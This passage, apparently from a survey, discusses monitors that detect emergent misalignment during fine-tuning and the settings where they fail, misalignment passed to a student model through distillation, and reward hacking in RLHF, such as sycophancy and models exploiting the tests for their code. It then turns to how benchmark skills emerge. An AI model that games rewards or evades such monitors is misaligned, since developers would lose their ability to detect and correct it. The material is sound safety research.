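Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, moved the activations in nearly the same direction as LoRA but much faster. Position on the main axis took about 60 steps to build up under LoRA and stopped changing within 10 under full fine-tuning. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.931, but its predicted rates were too low, so many dangerous checkpoints fell below the 6% threshold. Lowering the threshold to 3.5% produced the recalibrated figures in the table. The researchers chose that value using the test labels, so these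 figures show what recalibration could achieve at best. Checkpoints every 10 steps would also leave little room for an early warning, since most of the movement is over by the first one.

A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models worked for Phi-4, one of the two larger models, but failed completely for the other, a larger Qwen, even though a smaller Qwen was among the four. Calibrating on the larger Qwen's own runs then recovered most of the lost performance. A developer could not have predicted the failure for Qwen from the result for Phi-4.

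Longer training caused false alarms. Over 626 steps of training on ordinary instructions, the models stayed safe but their activations gradually moved a long way, and an alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of these checkpoints. The researchers added a long harmless run to the calibration data and made the alarm account for the number of steps. It then caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of the safe ones.

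When fine-tuning began from a model that was already misaligned, the original monitor never raised an alarm. The monitor measures drift from the starting model, and a model that starts out misaligned may not have much further to move. A recalibrated monitor could catch these checkpoints only by also flagging many that were less misaligned. The developer therefore has to know from some other source that the starting model is not already misaligned.

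Replacing the prompts used to extract the directions with paraphrases written by GPT-4.1 hardly changed the AUROC, but it raised the share of dangerous checkpoints missed at the 6% threshold from 1.8% to 8.8%. The ranking of checkpoints is generally more robust than the threshold, but an alarm needs a reliable threshold as well as a reliable ranking.

### How training data and method affect what appears

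Misalignment can also vary with the kind of request, which a single overall rate doesn't show. Askin and colleagues made 12 datasets by combining three subject domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned models on misaligned responses from one dataset at a time and tested them on all 12.

Misalignment spread more easily across domains than across tasks. In every subject, a model trained on misaligned tutoring became a much more misaligned tutor than a model trained on misaligned critique. Misalignment also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do. Even within one dataset, some prompts leave more room for a harmful but coherent answer than others. An open question about a risky investment leaves far more room than a request to summarise a passage of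 mathematics.

When misalignment appears to begin should therefore depend on the test. If training on bad tutoring only weakly affects critique, measured misalignment may pass 6% early on tutoring prompts but late or never on critique prompts. A regressor would then learn a different relationship between drift and danger depending on which test it was fitted to. Nghiem and colleagues' results agree with a separate safety test, which suggests that the choice of test did not affect them much, but the study did not vary task and domain separately.

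Askin and colleagues also trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial sequences, so that they could control how well it had learned each task. Every task had two coherent answers, such as the first or the last item in a sequence, and they arbitrarily labelled one misaligned. The effect of fine-tuning on the misaligned answer spread further when the model had already learned the task well. The comparison covers only six tasks, and the artificial answers are not harmful, so it is better evidence about how a learned behaviour generalises than about harm.

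Misalignment can also pass from one model to another through data that look harmless, an effect known as subliminal learning. Askin and colleagues tested this with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and a misaligned teacher supplies only the probability of each token the student chose. The student became misaligned without training on any of the teacher's text, and more strongly than when it trained on the teacher's responses. For a given teacher, the data affected how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher determined which tasks and domains the misalignment affected most.

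This is a serious problem for screening data in advance. A persona-vector score depends on the training text, which in on-policy distillation comes from a student that starts out aligned. The misalignment comes from the teacher's probabilities, which the score does not include. Monitoring the student's activations might still work, since it does not depend on where the misalignment came from, but Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor only on ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

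Removing the misalignment was easier than predicting where it would spread. Fine-tuning on aligned responses from almost any of the 12 datasets brought the misalignment rate close to zero, even when the task differed from the one that caused it.

### Predicting reward hacking between checkpoints

Many developers also train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Reward hacking occurs when the language model exploits flaws in the reward model, so its scores rise while its responses get worse.

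*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that during training, developers usually watch the reward and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Earlier experiments found that past a certain divergence, the reward keeps rising while people's preference for the responses declines. Neither curve shows where this decline begins, so developers need a separate test of quality to find it.

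The turning point also comes at different times for different flaws. In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that reward and true performance rose together for a long time before sycophancy made them diverge. When the reward model favoured long responses, true performance peaked early and then declined. The divergence came soonest when the model learned to exploit the tests for its code, and true performance then fell below its pre-RLHF level. A warning rule based on the number of training steps would not work for all three flaws.

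In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) classifies the change from each RLHF checkpoint to the next. A change counts as reward hacking if the reward rises while outside judges' scores fall, and as collapse if both fall. Two further categories cover other mismatches between the reward model and the judges, or among the judges. Averages over checkpoints can hide reward hacking. Suppose the reward goes from 2.0 to 2.4 to 2.8 over three checkpoints, while the judges' score goes from 6.0 to 7.5 to 6.8. Both end higher than they started, but the second change is reward hacking.

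Barez and colleagues report that a model fitted to measurements from the training process predicts future reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82. This is well below the trait-space monitor's 0.989, but the tasks differ because the reward-hacking model has to predict something that has not happened yet. AUROC also does not measure how many false alarms a developer would have to accept. The experiments used Abahana's compact RLHF pipeline, so the figure may not hold for larger ones.

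Barez and colleagues name three of the signals: the reward model's uncertainty, the language model's drift from its starting point, and the diversity of its outputs. None of these is a direction or circuit in the language model. The reward model is a separate network. Researchers usually compute drift from the language model's output probabilities, not its activations, and they can measure diversity from the responses alone. The result is therefore evidence that reward hacking can be predicted from the training process, but not that a mechanism forms inside the model beforehand.

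However, Nghiem and colleagues cite work by Wilhelm and others that detects reward hacking from a model's activations while the model generates a response. Like the trait-space monitor, this method identifies a problem as it occurs, whereas Abahana's predictor forecasts what will happen later in training.

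## Skills on benchmarks: sudden scores and predictable order

Developers also want to know which skills a larger or longer-trained model will have. They usually measure skills with benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. Researchers have traced the circuits behind only a few of the skills that benchmarks test, so most forecasts rely on scores or on general statistics of the weights and activations. Whether a skill seems to emerge suddenly also depends on how the benchmark is scored.

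### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2022, Wei and others called an ability emergent if small models perform at chance and models above a certain size or amount of training compute perform far better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of multi-step reasoning and few-shot translation, where the prompt includes a few sample translations. Wei and others compared models of different sizes, while most research on circuit formation compares checkpoints of one model. The same scoring problem affects both kinds of comparison.

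Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right | Log-probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
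| 0.50 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 | −4.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | −2.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.5 |

Accuracy per token rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but most of the gain in whole-answer accuracy comes between the last two rows. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his co-authors found mostly smooth curves when they replotted results with continuous measures. They accepted that some jumps could be real and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models.

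All-or-nothing scoring can also make an internal signal seem to rise long before whole-answer accuracy, even if the signal rose at the same time as per-token accuracy. The same problem could arise with copying accuracy for induction heads.

### Jumps that survive continuous scoring

Du and colleagues tested the objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They used checkpoints of language models and two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and replaced accuracy with two continuous scores. One was the probability of the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which for a single question is

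Σ_j (y_j − p_j)²,

where p_j is the probability the model gives option j, and y_j is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, and one that gives the correct option 0.4 and the others 0.2 each scores 0.48. Lower is better.

Accuracy and both continuous scores began to improve markedly only when the pre-training loss fell below a certain value. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes this definition.

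This is good evidence that accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring did not create the change. But a bend that looks sharp when plotted against loss may look gradual when plotted against training steps, because a small drop in loss can take many steps late in training. The bend could also come from models learning to handle multiple-choice questions rather than learning the subjects.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) looks for abrupt differences between seeds instead. It scores each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous version of requiring every token to be right. If nine tokens have a loss of 0.05 and the tenth has a loss of 3, the answer scores 3, although the average loss is 0.345. Under this score, runs with different seeds still fell into two groups on a test of adding longer numbers, so ordinary accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring was not the only cause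 of the split.

Accuracy can hide clusters of runs as well as create them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with 80 seeds on two small Qwen2.5 models, in which researchers reset part of the final attention layer and output layer and then continued training. Continuous scores sometimes revealed a cluster of poorly performing runs that accuracy hid.

The same survey also reports a re-analysis of public leaderboard results that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. It covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. The twelve include MMLU, where Du and colleagues found a clear bend. The results may be compatible, because leaderboard models differ in design and training data. If each family improves abruptly at a different size, the combined results can look gradual, just as average loss can hide abrupt changes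 in individual skills.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported cases of emergence. They regard it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

### A similar order in different models

Even if it is hard to tell when a model acquires a skill, the skill's place in the order may be predictable. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which says that models acquire skills in a stable order during pre-training, with simple skills before the combinations that use them.

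They wrote 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. The simple tasks included copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word, naming a country's capital and doing arithmetic. The composite tasks combined several operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families. The two LLM360 models were trained on very different data, one mainly on natural language and the other with a focus on code. They used about 20 checkpoints from each model, all from its first trillion training tokens.

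A task emerged at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues then compared the order in each pair of models with Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's positions in the two orders. If two models learn five tasks in the same order except that the first two are swapped, ρ is 0.9.

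Across the 45 pairs of models, ρ averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models learned copying and simple pronoun questions early, followed by changes between upper and lower case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need stored knowledge. They learned harder reasoning and many composite tasks last or not at all. The order also agreed across model families, so the agreement does not depend on shared training data.

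It does depend on the rule for dating a skill, as a further comparison of nine models shows.

| A task has emerged when accuracy reaches | Average ρ | Lowest ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds because a weak model can reach a relative threshold without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose best accuracy is 10% reaches half of its best at 5%. This objection is reasonable, but fixed thresholds confuse when a model learns a task with how well it eventually does it. Every model reaches 80% on a hard task late or never, and the tasks a model never learns tie for last in its order. Some of the agreement between models' orders may therefore show only that the same tasks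 are hard for different models.

The scoring could also contribute, because an answer counts only if it matches exactly. To get 80% of answers right, a model needs a per-token accuracy of 0.80 if answers are one token long, but about 0.98 if they are ten tokens long. Tasks with longer answers would then tend to emerge later in every model, even if per-token accuracy improved at the same rate on all tasks.

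The evidence that simple skills emerge before their combinations is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one component, and in three it emerged before both. Ties count as support for this order, and they are more likely because the checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) offers some further support for a stable order, using probabilities instead of an accuracy threshold. Pythia models began to learn correct word forms, such as "I love books" rather than "I love book", within about 100 million tokens. Their vectors for the tested words began to approach their final values only after a billion tokens. The researchers conclude that models learn word forms before meanings. But using similarity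 to the final vector can date the learning of meaning too late, as it can with features.

### Predicting the learning curve of a held-out task

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations could predict its learning curve on a composite task without using its scores on that task during training. For each task, they took prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged the activations at the last token. (For one model, they used the outputs of selected attention heads instead.) They then predicted the held-out task's accuracy at step t as

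â(t) = kᵀ·(K + λI)⁻¹·y(t).

Here y(t) lists the accuracies on the other tasks at step t, K contains the similarities between those tasks' vectors, k contains their similarities to the held-out task's vector, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The prediction is a weighted sum of the other tasks' learning curves, with weights that depend on how similar the tasks' vectors are.

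They held out 26 composite tasks, one at a time, in each of nine models. The average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models, and the predicted accuracy was off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. In OLMo-2-7B, R² was 0.99 for translating a French word into English and capitalising it, but only 0.51 for the same task from English to French.

R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and true curves, which measures their shape and ignores their height. A predicted curve at exactly half the true height would have an R² of 1. When the predictions used only simple tasks, R² for OLMo-2-13B rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. The error grew in all nine models, which suggests that predicting how well a model does on one composite task requires its results on other composite tasks. Learning curves that rise and then level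 off also tend to correlate with each other, which makes a high R² easier to achieve.

The results show a link between a model's representations and its learning history, but they are not forecasts, because the prediction for step t uses the other tasks' scores at step t. The method also cannot predict a skill before the model first succeeds at it, because the held-out task's vector comes from prompts that the model already answers correctly.

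The order in which models learn skills could help predict which skill a new model will learn next, but not when. For example, a model that can translate words but cannot yet do multi-step arithmetic is more likely to learn arithmetic next than a model that cannot translate. Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks to check whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule.

### Emergence laws from fine-tuned models

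In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when a skill will appear, using only models that still perform at about chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the skill emerge in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it emerge in even weaker ones. Researchers can measure how capable a model must be for the skill to emerge with several amounts of data, then estimate how capable it must be with almost none.

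They describe performance as a function of a model's pre-training loss L:

performance = A·max(E − L, 0) + B.

Performance stays at B until the loss falls to E, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope A. For D fine-tuning examples, they model the point of emergence as

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. To predict few-shot performance without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

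Suppose α is 1 and fine-tuning on 10,000, 1,000 and 100 examples makes the skill emerge at losses of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. Each tenfold cut in data lowers the loss at which the skill emerges by 0.1, so with a ten-example prompt it should emerge at a loss of 1.8. Researchers whose best model has a loss of 1.88 can therefore forecast this even though that model still fails the few-shot test.

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the observed loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table compares the compute used to train the first model that showed the skill with the compute used to train the best model in the earliest successful forecast.

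| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead, in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

The result for GSM8K is less secure than the others because a forecast that used more checkpoints than the earliest successful one narrowly failed.

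The researchers used weaker models to forecast how stronger ones would perform, but they already knew the stronger models' results. They compared versions of the formula on the same four benchmarks, and the version they used was generally the most accurate. They also chose benchmarks on which larger models were known to succeed, so the experiments cannot show how often the method would predict a skill that never develops.

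Snell and colleagues used LLaMA 2, a family of models from Meta, to forecast when larger models would begin to solve problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the skill would emerge at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this without a larger model trained on the same data. Their estimate also shows that an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss, which counted as a success in the main tests, can mean a large difference in model size.

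The method needs a training set for each skill, and Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up an internal change or brings out a skill the model already has. Measuring a known circuit before and after fine-tuning could help distinguish the two.

### How much one run says about another

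A forecast based on one run applies to other runs only if they develop in a similar way. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by training five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. The new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints and, with the original runs, brought the total to ten runs per size.

The runs were similar overall. At every size, models began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and runs of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy. They agreed less about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

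κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

From about step 10,000, agreement between seeds (κ) was about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, two models with this level of agreement choose the same answer to 62.5% of the questions, compared with 25% by chance. One run can therefore be a fair guide to another run's total score but a poor guide to which questions it will answer correctly. Agreement was higher at step 1,000, at about 0.7, but possibly only because all the models favoured the same wrong answers.

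Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters failed, with spikes in loss and sharp drops in accuracy. None of the 40 smaller runs met the researchers' definition of an outlier. If every seed has the same chance of failure at 410 million parameters, two failures in ten runs are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. A developer with only one run could not tell whether it was typical. For skills such as the addition task in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, where seeds fall into two groups, the most useful forecast would be a probability of success, and estimating it also requires several runs.

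The weights of the failed runs looked unusual well before their scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their overall size and variance, then fitted a hidden Markov model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. The other runs of this size passed through the states in order, but the two failed runs entered the third state too early and never made the usual move to the fourth.

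At this size, the time a run spent in each state predicted its final accuracy with an R² of 0.99. This mostly reflects the difference between two failed runs and eight ordinary ones. At the smaller sizes, where no run failed, R² was between 0.03 and 0.75. State models fitted to training runs of smaller models, with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters, also identified the two failed runs, so the pattern isn't specific to one size.

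But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%) to make a reliable prediction. An early difference that is clear after the run ends may still be too ambiguous to act on during the run.

### What the forecasts need and what they provide

The four methods differ most in how much of the outcome researchers must already know.

| Method | What it requires | What it provides |
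|---|---|---|
| Emergence law (Snell and colleagues) | Weaker models, training data for the task and many fine-tuning runs | The loss at which a skill should appear, 2 to 4 times ahead in compute |
| Order of skills (Liu and colleagues) | Checkpoints of other models and a set of tests | Which skills are likely to come next, but not when |
| Similarity between task vectors (Liu and colleagues) | Activations from a model that can already do the task, and learning curves for related tasks | An estimate of the past learning curve |
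| States of the weights (van der Wal and colleagues) | Weight statistics from several seeds and 84% of a run | Whether the run will end with unusually low accuracy |

Only the emergence law predicts far enough ahead to be useful when a skill will appear, and it doesn't use the model's internals. Two other forecasts that Barez and colleagues describe don't use them either. One predicts whether a model will memorise a particular training text, based on smaller models or an early part of the same training run. The other uses a model's responses to a small sample of queries to estimate the risk of rare harmful behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries.

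Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence on internal signals is retrospective. They consider the recall circuits and grammatical attention patterns good evidence that internal changes can come first, but say such signals need prospective tests before developers can rely on them.

The closest exceptions come from fine-tuning. Researchers can score training data with persona vectors before training, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and others in which signals available before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the resulting model would be. Nghiem and colleagues also fixed their trait directions in advance, but their alarm gave almost no advance warning. None of these results shows that an internal signal can predict a new skill during pre-training.

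Barez and colleagues also describe how developers could act on a warning. Developers would first choose a quantity to monitor, and decide what range is acceptable and what to do if the model leaves it. They would then check the quantity at each checkpoint. If it fell outside the range, they could change the training data or return to an earlier checkpoint, then test whether the problem had gone and whether it came back. This testing matters because interventions can have side effects. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, deleting some personal information from the training data made the model memorise more of what remained.

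According to the survey, no published system carries out this whole process at scale. Persona vectors come closest, since researchers have used them in fine-tuning to monitor a trait and limit how much of it a model acquires. Other work covers only part of the process. For example, researchers have filtered text related to biological hazards out of the pre-training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models, but they did not do this in response to a warning during the run.

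The acceptable range would be hard to set in pre-training, because developers would need to know how much the signal varies between successful runs. Measuring that variation requires training several models of the same size, and van der Wal and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to do this above 410 million parameters.
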